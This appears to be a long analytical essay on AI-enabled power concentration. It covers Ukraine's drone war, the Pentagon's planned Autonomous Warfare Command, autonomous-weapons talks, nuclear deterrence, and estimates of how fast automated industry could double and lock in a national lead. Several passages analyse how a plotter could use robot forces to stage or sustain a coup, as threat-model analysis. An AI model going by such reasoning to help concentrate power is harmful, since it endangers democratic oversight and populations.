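Even if the count is right, Ukraine used about 27 drones for each Russian casualty, assuming it flew them as fast as it now makes them. Many of those drones would have scouted, attacked vehicles or crashed after the Russians jammed their signals.

*‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold because Ukraine lacks soldiers. This partly supports the premise, since commanders who couldn't find enough people kept fighting with machines. But Ukraine makes millions of drones and its shortage of infantry still matters, which suggests that drones can't fully replace soldiers.

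People still fly nearly all of these weapons. Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones that choose and strike targets on their own have appeared in a few conflicts but are not widely used. A small attack drone typically has a crew of two to four, including a pilot and someone who prepares the batteries and explosives. One crew can use many drones, but a large fleet still needs many people. If a crew of four launched ten drones a day, Ukraine would need about 11,000 people on duty to fly the drones it makes each day, not counting relief shifts, instructors and mechanics. Those crews could refuse to attack their own capital, just as infantry could.

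The drones have also left Ukraine dependent on China, which is friendlier to Russia. Ukraine got nearly all its drone components from China in 2022, according to Fulco's *Ukraine Cuts Chinese Drone Dependence, But Critical Gaps Remain*. It has since cut that dependence drastically, but it still can't replace some essential parts in the numbers it needs at a price it can afford. Hood's *Ukraine's Drone War Exposes An Uncomfortable Reliance On China* cites a waiver of EU procurement rules as a sign of how much Kyiv still needs those parts. ABC News' *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?* (2026) also treats Chinese technology as the arsenal's weak point.

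After four years of war, Ukraine still hasn't finished switching to other suppliers, despite having a very strong reason to do so. This suggests that chokepoints in civilian robot parts are harder to get around than Nexperia's quick recovery implied. A ruler who replaced soldiers with drones might need the cooperation of fewer citizens but more foreign suppliers.

### The Pentagon's new command and the talks in Geneva

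Three of Forethought's four routes require automated armies, and the United States is trying to automate its military quickly. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the US military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026).

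*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo from Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the project to set up the command and report directly to Hegseth. They want to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, and they aim for it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. They want to send President Trump a choice of commander by January 7, 2027. They also set a December 4 deadline for directing the services on career fields for robotics, so the Pentagon evidently expects to need many people to run its machines.

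Creating a combatant command takes an act of Congress. West and Strasiser planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December, but wrote that without legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This ability to delegate matters more for the flawed command structure than the number of drones does. Forethought recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and a single headquarters for drones makes that harder to guarantee. Still, Vincent reports no sign that the new command's weapons would choose their own targets or that its commander would operate outside the usual chain of command.

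International law is moving more slowly. On November 21, 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, but any of the 128 countries in the weapons convention can block a decision. Advocacy groups blamed Russia above all, and said it and the United States want fewer limits on developing such weapons.

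A strong treaty would slow the automation of armies and so delay the three routes that depend on it, but it might do little to stop a ruler from using robots at home. The convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. A president could therefore follow every rule made under it and still send armed robots against a crowd. Limits on that would have to come from national law, which a coup would overturn.

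### Supplying a force without soldiers

An army that no longer needs people to fight may still need them to supply and maintain it. Its machines need fuel or electricity, ammunition, repairs and transport, and anyone who can cut off one of these has some of the power that soldiers used to have.

Transport is the easiest part of a supply line to automate. Between 2011 and 2014 the US Marine Corps used two uncrewed helicopters to carry more than 2,000 tonnes of cargo in Afghanistan. Ukrainian units use small ground robots to carry ammunition forward, and ArmyInform reports that Ukraine has developed drones specifically for evacuating casualties. Automated driving is harder on a bombed road than on the streets where Waymo runs its taxis, but an army can accept more accidents than Waymo can.

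People still do most of the handling at either end. They load the truck, connect the fuel hose, fit the explosive to the drone and work out why a motor has stopped. These jobs involve awkward objects and unexpected faults, which today's robots handle badly. As a result, an "unmanned" aircraft can need a large staff. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people, including crews, mechanics and analysts, to keep one Predator drone on patrol around the clock.

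The need for repairs matters more the longer a robot force has to operate. Suppose a plotter has 2,000 robot guards that break down at random, on average once every 30 days. Without repairs, about 1,800 would still work after three days, which is plenty for a coup, but only about 740 would work after a month and 100 after three months. If each repair took six hours, the plotter would need about 50 full-time technicians to keep all 2,000 running. At the same rate, an occupying force of a million robots would need 25,000 technicians.

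A plotter could stockpile automated weapons beforehand and seize a government without any mechanics. Staying in power would then require some technicians, a working electricity grid, and workers to make spare parts. The secret build-up has an advantage over the other three routes because a company with automated factories could also make its own spares. A plotter who hacked an army's robots would still depend on that army's depots.

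The problem is worse in a real war because drones are used up like ammunition, even when they do the work of soldiers. At Ukraine's rate of 27,000 a day, a stock of a million would last just over five weeks. Such an army depends largely on its factories, so a halt in production would weaken it almost as surely as a mutiny.

A ruler would probably find it easier to get mechanics to cooperate than to get soldiers to. A depot technician doesn't have to shoot at a crowd, and a worker who winds motors may not know where they go. AI could also guide replacement workers through repairs or factory work step by step. But resisting takes less courage for these workers than mutiny does for soldiers, because they can work slowly or do the job badly. This kind of resistance takes weeks to have an effect, and a ruler with armed robots could use that time to threaten them.

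Premise four will therefore hold for taking power sooner than for keeping it. With technology not far beyond today's, autonomous weapons could let a plotter do without soldiers for a few days. To do without people permanently, the plotter would also need automated repair, transport, energy and parts production, which amounts to an automated economy.

### Can drones defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A state that dominated the world by force would have to deal with rivals who own nuclear weapons. It could have more drones and factories than everyone else combined and still lose several cities in the attempt. Some of the arithmetic is simple. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, and the attacker first destroys most of them on the ground or at sea, then shoots down most of those that the rival manages to launch:

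| Share destroyed before launch | Share of the rest shot down | Warheads expected to land | Chance that at least one lands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 2 | 88% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.5 | 40% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 2% |

The attacker has to succeed almost perfectly, twice, on the first attempt, without being able to rehearse against the real enemy. The table also assumes that each warhead's fate is independent, which is too favourable to the attacker, because if one submarine escapes detection, all its missiles survive. Cheap drones don't help much against a warhead that arrives from space at several kilometres a second. A rival that saw the defences growing could build more warheads, keep its missiles on higher alert, or even strike while it still could.

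Automated industry might still let a state overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A state with enormous industrial output could build enough underwater drones to follow the rival's submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors. Superhuman hackers might get into the rival's warning and command systems. Ukraine has shown that drones can reach part of a nuclear arsenal. In June 2025 it smuggled small drones deep into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy long-range bombers at several air bases, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

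But bombers parked in the open are the easiest part of an arsenal to hit, while submarines under the ice are among the hardest. Russia could absorb the attack because it harmed only a small part of the country's nuclear force. An attempt to disarm a country completely would leave its leaders with little reason to hold back. Drone superiority alone therefore seems unlikely to defeat a large and alert nuclear power within a few years. A small arsenal without submarines would be much more exposed. Superintelligent weapons design makes any forecast beyond a few years very uncertain.

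A dominant state might not need to attack a nuclear-armed rival if it could outproduce it instead. Nuclear threats are credible mainly against invasion or destruction, and few governments would start a nuclear war because another country's industry was growing too fast. The rival could keep its territory and independence while its share of world output shrank to almost nothing.

Nuclear weapons offer no protection against a coup at home, and could help whoever wins it. A group that seized the government of a nuclear state would also control its arsenal, provided the missile crews still obeyed, and this would give foreign armies a strong reason not to intervene.

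## How fast automated factories could multiply

To outproduce the rest of the world, a state would need industry that grows far faster than any has before. Premise five is that automated industry compounds, so a lead in it grows. The reasoning is that once machines can do all the work of making more machines, output could double every year or two instead of every few decades.

### Why labour limits growth today

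Companies can build machines as fast as they can pay for them, but they can't manufacture the workers to run them. Suppose a factory with 100 workers and 100 machines produces enough in a year to make 50 more machines. Without more workers, most of the new machines stand idle, and the next year's output is still close to 50 machines. Now suppose the factory can also make robots that replace workers and cost as much as a machine. It makes 25 machines and 25 robots, so its output rises by a quarter, and it can keep growing at that rate every year.

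Another factory is a bad investment if nobody is free to work in it. Binder thinks this shortage of workers explains why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

*Explosive Growth from AI*, a paper by Epoch AI, explains that in standard growth theory, doubling both workers and machines more than doubles output, because a larger economy also produces more inventions. If companies could multiply their workers as easily as their machines, growth would keep accelerating. Epoch AI considers this strong but not conclusive evidence, because something other than labour may also be holding growth back.

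### A supply chain that copies itself

The whole network of factories, mines and power stations has to copy itself, rather than each robot, so together these plants must make everything they use. A robot's arm needs a motor, the motor needs copper wire, and the wire needs a mine, a smelter and a lot of electricity. Mining, smelting and generating electricity all require machines, which come from factories that need motors and wire too.

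An automated industry can start growing before it can make everything it needs, because its owners can buy the rest. But it can't outgrow its suppliers for long. If it made 99% of its parts and bought the other 1% from a gear maker that couldn't expand, it would stop growing once it was using all the gears that firm could make, unless engineers found a way to use fewer. The same limit applies to any human labour it still needs.

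So the time the whole chain would take to make a second copy of everything in it, including slow-to-build things such as power stations, is a better guide to how fast automated industry could grow than the time a factory needs to make 1,000 robots.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

In their Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar estimated this doubling time in two ways. Both estimates assume today's machines, controlled by cheap AI as skillfully as people control their own bodies.

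One paper's estimate treats American manufacturing as a single factory that builds more factories. In 2022, manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper prints both as billions, which doesn't change the ratio). If all of that value took the form of new plants and machines, manufacturing would double its capital in 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about 2.1 years. This assumes that the new machines do nothing until the doubling is complete. If each one started work immediately, doubling would take about 17 months.

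The estimate ignores labour, which is roughly half the cost of production, and complex factories often take more than a year to build. But automated plants could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think superhuman AI managers might get two to four times as much output from the same equipment. After adjusting for these factors, they estimate about a year or less.

The boost from AI managers is the most speculative of these adjustments, and without it the estimate stays closer to two years. The estimate also covers only manufacturing. Power stations and pipelines need much more capital per dollar of output than factories, and a growing industry would have to build more of those too.

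The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and, under expert control, might be twice as productive, so it would earn $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar point out that this is too quick, because the $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost. A manufacturer normally spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. For the number of robots to double in a year, the full cost of a new factory has to be spread over one year's production. Suppose the factory accounts for half of the robot's price. Doubling in one year would raise that $50,000 to $500,000, far more than the robot earns in that time. Doubling in two years would raise it to only $250,000, while the robot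 would earn $480,000. Earnings and costs balance at about 19 months.

Davidson and Hadshar put the adjusted figure at one to two years, then reduce it to about a year because AI would also replace the designers and managers whose pay is part of the robot's price. They rightly give this method less weight than the other, because it relies on today's wages. A robot can earn $240,000 only while manual labour is scarce and there are machines for it to work with. Millions of robots competing for the same jobs would each earn less.

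The paper's main text estimates that robots would initially double in about a year, but an appendix concludes "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. An initial doubling time of one to three years seems a fair estimate.

### Why later doublings could be faster

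If a robot's cost halves, the same factories can make twice as many robots, and the doubling time halves too. Costs usually fall as producers gain experience. An experience curve measures this as the number of times production has to double before the cost halves.

Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable curve for robots, so they used other industries as a guide. Chemical producers needed 1 to 10 doublings, hardware makers 1 to 2.5 and energy industries 2 to 10, while the figure for the whole economy was about 3. They guess that robots would need between 1 and 5. The effect on growth depends heavily on which figure is right. This table starts with a doubling time of one year and halves it whenever the cost halves:

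| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for robots to multiply 512-fold |
| --- | --- |
| Cost never falls | 9 years |
| 5 | 7 years |
| 3 | 5 years 3 months |
| 1 | 2 years |

Taken literally, any fixed experience curve leads to infinite output in a finite time. In the bottom row the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, so any number of them would fit within two years. Other limits would stop this, such as the time it takes to build a steelworks. Experience curves are therefore a reasonable guide to the first few doublings but a poor one after that.

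It's also unclear whether AI would learn at the same rate as people have. One commenter on Forethought's paper argued that superintelligent engineers would learn more from each doubling than human engineers do. But they would still have to wait for parts to wear out. The whole chain would also have to get cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar warn that if another part of the chain had a worse experience curve than robots, it could hold back everything else.

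### Binder's input-output model

Binder's 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tries to include the whole supply chain. It uses input-output tables, which are official statistics on what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables are for 2017 and cover 402 industries. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into a dollar's worth of aluminium, and companion tables show which buildings and machines each industry owns.

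The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. An economy with two kinds of equipment is enough to show the idea. A factory machine builds one new piece of equipment a year, of either kind, and a generator powers three factory machines. Nothing wears out and nobody consumes anything. With 100 pieces of equipment, growth depends on the mix:

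| Factory machines | Generators | Factory machines with power | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 88 | 12 | 36 | 36% |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 75% |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 60% |

The economy grows fastest when 75% of its equipment is machines and 25% is generators. It then grows 75% a year, which is its von Neumann growth rate. Each machine needs a third of a generator to run, so making one piece of equipment a year takes 1⅓ pieces, and 1 ÷ 1⅓ is 0.75. At that rate, the economy doubles in about 15 months, compared with a year if the machines needed no generators.

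An economy that starts with the wrong mix of machines and generators can correct it. With 88 machines and 12 generators, it builds only 36 pieces of equipment in the first year. If 22 of those are generators, it ends the year with 102 machines and 34 generators. That is the ideal ratio, so it can grow by 75% a year from then on.

Binder does this calculation for 398 industries, plus two new ones that make robots and run data centres. If *x* lists every industry's output and *g* is the growth rate, then

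*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *A* gives the materials that each industry uses up, *D* the equipment it must replace and *B* the equipment it needs for each dollar of output. The von Neumann rate is the highest *g* at which some mix of industries can satisfy the equation. Binder assumes that robots and AI do all the work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017.

The table gives the resulting doubling times in months, with each row adding a cost to the row above:

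| What the calculation includes | Plants staffed around the clock, with normal downtime | Plants that never stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Construction delays | 14 | 9 |
| A share of output for consumption | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the two columns, which gives a doubling time of about a year if its owners reinvest everything. Plants can't realistically run without stopping, because cutting tools wear out and hot equipment has to cool.

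In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from under 5% of output today to almost 20%, and machinery from 1% to 17%. Robots would make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%, so most of the effort would go into buildings and heavy equipment. In Binder's results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18, before any delays. That is a significant slowdown, although Binder writes that such a rise wouldn't affect growth significantly.

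Construction delays matter because equipment in an unfinished factory produces nothing. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials arrive throughout the work, so their average wait is about half the building time. Binder assumes that structures wait six months and equipment one month. If structures waited two years and equipment six months, the doubling time without the mining and energy costs would be 18 months.

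The model's main weakness is that it works with averages. A single industry can include dozens of products, so the model can't represent a shortage of one crucial part, such as the precision reducers that two Japanese firms dominate. The equipment data are even coarser, covering only about 70 broad groups. Binder also assumes a closed economy, in which the United States would make everything it now imports. A cruder version of the model gives doubling times of 1 to 1.8 years for other rich countries, excluding two with distorted data. It doesn't cover China, where most of the world's new industrial robots go.

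### From today's economy to an automated one

The one-year figure applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the actual American economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods but few of the machine tools needed for rapid growth. Binder keeps consumption at today's level, so that living standards don't fall, and looks for the fastest way to build up everything else.

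Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small. Electricity would take the longest of the key industries, since it's a large part of the economy and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Binder uses electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the whole economy's size. If plants ran around the clock and new equipment worked immediately, utilities would double in 2.4 years. With half-year delays and half of output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

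Robots would multiply much faster, from almost none to about 20 million in the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. All these dates count from when machines can do every job, so any wait for capable robots comes first. They partly overlap with the production lag, though, because companies would build many of the same factories during that lag.

Existing factories and buildings would speed up the growth of automated industry surprisingly little. The United States has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, but much of this is housing, shops and hospitals that people are using, and houses can't be used to make steel. Even if builders could recycle an unrealistically large share of these assets, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner.

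A separate automated sector could grow quickly even with little outside investment, because it would soon fund most of its own growth. Binder estimates that if investors put 13% of GDP a year into the sector, about what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing, it would match the existing economy in about five years. With only 0.1% of GDP a year, it would take about twelve years.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which the savings from machines and AI labour cover the investment needed to continue automating. Before breakaway, automation still needs other funding, so a financial crisis or a loss of confidence could stall it even if the robots worked perfectly.

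### Cheaper equipment and smaller machines

Binder regards a one-year doubling time as conservative because it assumes 2017 methods, which suit human workers and low interest rates. An automated mine needs no offices or canteen. A machine that lasts thirty years is also poor value in an economy that doubles every year, because all the machines in use today would make up less than a thousandth of the total stock after ten years. A cheaper machine that wore out sooner would be better. Some old methods might return. A 1947 steel mill used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which becomes an advantage when robot workers are cheap.

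In the third part of the series, Binder combines such changes and estimates that output could double every four to eight months. Removing the offices is a safe assumption, but the savings from flimsier equipment are much less certain because they depend on how far engineers could simplify thousands of different machines.

The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers better technology, starting with energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it, and an economy that runs on such panels can't multiply faster than that. Binder describes a system of thin plastic panels and iron-air batteries that would last only about a year. Even counting the factories that make it, the system could double in ten days to a month. But it uses a type of solar cell nobody yet makes on a large scale, and robots and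 computer chips need much longer supply chains than panels do. The figure is best read as an upper limit on how fast the energy supply could grow, and the whole economy would probably grow more slowly.

Davidson and Hadshar add a final stage of nanotechnology, in which atomic-scale machines build whatever their owners want. They argue that small things can reproduce faster, noting that rat populations can double in about six weeks, fruit flies in days and some bacteria in hours. But these organisms don't have to manufacture parts such as gearboxes, and nobody has built anything like the machines Davidson and Hadshar imagine. This stage is speculative, and premise five doesn't depend on it.

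### Tasks that resist automation

If people still did one task in 20, an economy that doubled every year would reach Binder's 20-fold limit in a little over four years. That limit matches Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If 5% of a job can't go any faster, the whole job can never go more than 20 times as fast. A critic accused Forethought's paper of ignoring this law.

Binder assumes that workers released from the other 19 tasks can do the remaining one. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that the supply of each skill is fixed and that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so output can't keep growing unless more of those tasks get done. If the remaining task needed a skill that only one worker in ten had, output could only double before all of those workers were busy. Retraining others would help, but it might take years, while the machines doubled every year.

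In the same model, people stay necessary forever only if computing power is limited or an essential task would be infinitely expensive to automate. It is hard to believe that anything a human body can do would be infinitely expensive to automate. The set of tasks left to people may also shrink as the economy grows. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which data let firms automate more tasks. Accumulating data or capital alone gives only finite growth, but accumulating both can push output towards infinity in a finite time. Like the result from experience curves, this is not literally possible. Still, robot fleets could produce the training data that robots now lack, so tasks that resist automation seem more likely to slow growth for some years than to stop it for good.

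### Energy, minerals and power lines

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world has too little of the resources it now relies on for GDP to grow 30-fold. Binder agrees, at least about oil. By the time the economy had grown fourfold, it would have used up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal would last far longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. Running on solar or nuclear power at the costs Binder projects for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about a year and a half, not counting construction delays. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because it includes only four hours of battery storage, which wouldn't last a night.

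Minerals are a smaller problem at first, because mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper would become harder to extract. In a tenfold larger economy, miners would be digging ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with 0.5% today. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring if the wires are thicker. Motors could do without rare earths, but the alternative magnets are about a tenth as powerful. So a 30-fold expansion looks possible only with different materials and designs, and the input-output tables can't show how well those would work.

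Sunlight sets a more distant limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots that each use as much energy as a human body. That is about a billion times as many humanoids as companies have ever built, but powering them would take only about 500 times as much energy as people use today. Energy use would reach that level after nine doublings, so annual doubling couldn't last much beyond a decade on Earth unless each robot or factory used far less energy.

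Power lines may be a more immediate problem. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* puts construction time at 18 to 24 months for a data centre but seven to ten years or more for a high-voltage line. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive. Both waits are much longer than the delays Binder assumes, although permits and lawsuits account for much of the time a power line takes.

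A simplified version of Binder's model shows what such waits would do. Suppose the growth rate *g* would be 0.8 a year without delays, and all new equipment waits *L* years before it starts work. The growth rate then has to satisfy *g* = 0.8*e*^(−*gL*):

| Wait before new equipment starts work | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 10 months |
| 1 year | 17 months |
| 3 years | 2 years 3 months |
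| 7 years | 3 years 6 months |

Growth would continue even with a seven-year wait, because a wait holds back slow growth less than fast growth. But the first new equipment would still take seven years to arrive, so the wait would delay the start of the boom more than it would slow the boom later. Companies could avoid some of the wait by building power plants next to their factories.

### Regulation and slow adoption

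Governments could ban automated factories or slow their construction. In an interview for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Binder argues that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for rules that only add months to each project, as other construction delays do. A ban would stop projects altogether, but Binder expects bans to fail because the factories would move to the next state or country, and whoever let them in would become vastly richer.

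This seems right in the long run but overstated for the early years. A small country that welcomed the robots would still have to import gears, magnets and chips, and a few governments control most of the supply. If the United States, China and Japan all refused to export them, the country would have to develop its own versions first. But those governments would have to keep cooperating even though each would be tempted to build automated factories of its own. A ban by only one of them would mostly move the growth elsewhere.

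Adoption could also be slow without any regulation, as owners wait to see whether the machines work. Binder thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, which needed roads and tracks. The comparison fits software better than robots, which need new factories and people's trust. Slow adoption would delay the first doublings but wouldn't prevent rapid growth once the factories were running.

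### Economists' much lower forecasts

Most economists expect much slower growth. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the economists gave a 47% chance to moderate AI progress by 2030 and a 14% chance to extremely rapid progress. Even in the rapid case, respondents expected annual GDP growth of only 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). At 3.5% a year, an economy takes about 20 years to double.

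Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes physical expansion from growth in GDP, which depends on prices. If manufactured goods make up 10% of spending, doubling their output in a year adds about 10% to GDP. If the goods then become so cheap that they make up only 1% of spending, the next doubling adds about 1%. Most spending would go on services that people still wanted from other people, such as nursing or live music, which would become relatively expensive (economists call this cost disease). GDP could therefore grow quite slowly while factories doubled every year, even though factories matter more than GDP for making weapons.

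The survey's rapid scenario also stops short of full automation, since AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks but not all. Binder argues that a forecast of slow growth is really a prediction that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. This is only partly convincing, because the experts' disagreement came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from how soon they expected it to arrive.

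History supports the economists. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, the economist Matt Clancy notes that several transformative technologies since the first Industrial Revolution have come without explosive growth. Electricity and computers made workers more productive, but every new factory still needed people. Earlier machines always left plenty for people to do, which is a good reason to doubt that AI will automate everything. But no economy has ever been able to manufacture its workers, so this history is much weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did automate everything.

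### Possible or likely

Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder in September 2026, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is. Binder's calculation assumes full automation, and Binder accepts that economists may be right to doubt it will happen. The input-output tables can't show whether AI will master physical work, whether investors will keep reinvesting, or whether governments will let them.

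An industrial explosion can be unlikely even if each condition for it is likely. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI learns to do all remote work within some period, and also a 70% chance each that robots then become good enough, that owners reinvest heavily, and that governments allow it. If the four were independent, the chance of an industrial explosion would be 24%.

The four conditions aren't independent, though. An AI that could do all remote work would also speed up robotics research, and a government that feared a rival's factories would be more likely to fund and permit its own. This person's estimate should therefore be higher than 24%, but it can't exceed 70%, because an industrial explosion needs all four conditions.

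## When an industrial lead becomes permanent

If all four conditions hold and automated industry starts to double every year or so, then according to premise five, a lead in it would grow. Compounding alone doesn't cause this growth, because two economies that double at the same pace keep the same ratio of output.

### What a head start is worth

If a country starts *T* years before an otherwise identical rival, and each doubles its automated industry every *D* years, the country will be 2^(*T*/*D*) times as large as its rival by the time the rival starts. The ratio then stays there:

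| Head start | Doubling every 2 years | Every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 2 years | 2 | 4 | 256 | 17 million |

The advantage from a head start depends only on how many times industry doubles during it. If industry at first doubles every one to three years, a six-month lead gives a country only 12% to 41% more industry than its rival. If it doubles every year, a rival that began with twice as many factories would cancel out a one-year lead. The largest figures in the table couldn't be reached on Earth, where energy would probably run short after about nine doublings.

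Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that once machines do all the work, growth depends on how many new machines each machine can build in a year. If that number stays the same, the stock of machines grows by the same percentage every year. If better technology keeps raising it, growth speeds up, and the stock might double in the first year and triple in the second. A lead widens only when growth speeds up in this way.

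### When the bigger economy grows faster

Tom Davidson applies accelerating growth to whole countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which argues that a leader might eventually produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. The equation is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years and *k* sets the pace. At every moment the growth rate equals *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Here are two economies that start at 2 to 1, with *k* set at 0.05 so that the larger one begins by growing 10% a year and the smaller one 5%:

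| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |

The smaller economy reaches an output of 2 in year ten, so it is ten years behind, and it stays that far behind throughout. As growth speeds up, more doublings fit into those ten years. Davidson gives a more realistic case, in which one country's output is 50% larger than another's. At 3% growth, that puts it 14 years ahead. If both later speed up until they double every two years, the same 14 years contain seven doublings, which is a 128-fold difference in output. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as the distance between them grows.

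In year ten the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, which is impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that friction usually slows such growth long before that point, bending the curve into an S shape. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes another outcome for AI capability, in which growth speeds up until each new generation takes the shortest possible time, then continues at a steady, very fast pace. If industry did the same, a lead would widen only while the doubling time was falling. An economy one year ahead would have twice the output of its rival if output doubled every year, and 16 times if it doubled every three months. If the doubling time never fell further, the ratio would stay at 16.

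Even a mild shortage of land could end the acceleration. Trammell and Korinek work out a case in which land or some other fixed resource earns 5% of all income. Output then grows at 20 times the rate of technological progress, so if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year. This growth is extremely fast but steady, and steady growth doesn't widen a lead.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a more general condition for explosive growth. Better technology speeds up research, and higher output pays for more of it. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of other sectors was enough to produce explosive growth within six years. If that is right, growth could accelerate well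 before robots replace most workers, which would help a leader in AI during the robotics lag.

### Half the world's output

Davidson's equation treats each country as if it did not trade, but countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, it would face an economy three times its size. Under the equation, its share of world output would fall below 5% by the time the others had grown tenfold. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc must produce more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

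No country is close to that today, but Davidson thinks a leader in AI might get there. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the United States multiplied its output relative to the rest of the world by the same factor of eight, it would produce about 73% of world output. China would reach 67% if it did so instead. The analogy is loose because Britain needed four centuries, and it's easier to multiply a very small share by eight than to go from a quarter to nearly three-quarters while every other large country is trying to do the same.

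A group of allies could have a majority sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output, so they would lose their majority if Canada stayed out.

They would also have to trust each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. The allied bloc would have this problem because the United States makes up almost half of it and would need only Australia to form a majority. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, that members might use AI to make promises they couldn't break, or that they might accept the risk, as coup plotters do. A single country has less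 to fear because its government can stop half of the economy from splitting off.

### Cutting off trade

No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would have to rebuild whole industries. An American government would have to recreate the work of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, before it could expand chip production. Davidson supposes that a sudden break cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with 60% of the world economy would still have 60% afterwards. It would regain its old output in about 19 months if output doubled every year, or in 11 days if it doubled every week. A credible threat to stop trading might be enough to win it a deal that let it keep pulling ahead. It could also withdraw gradually, so that its output never fell.

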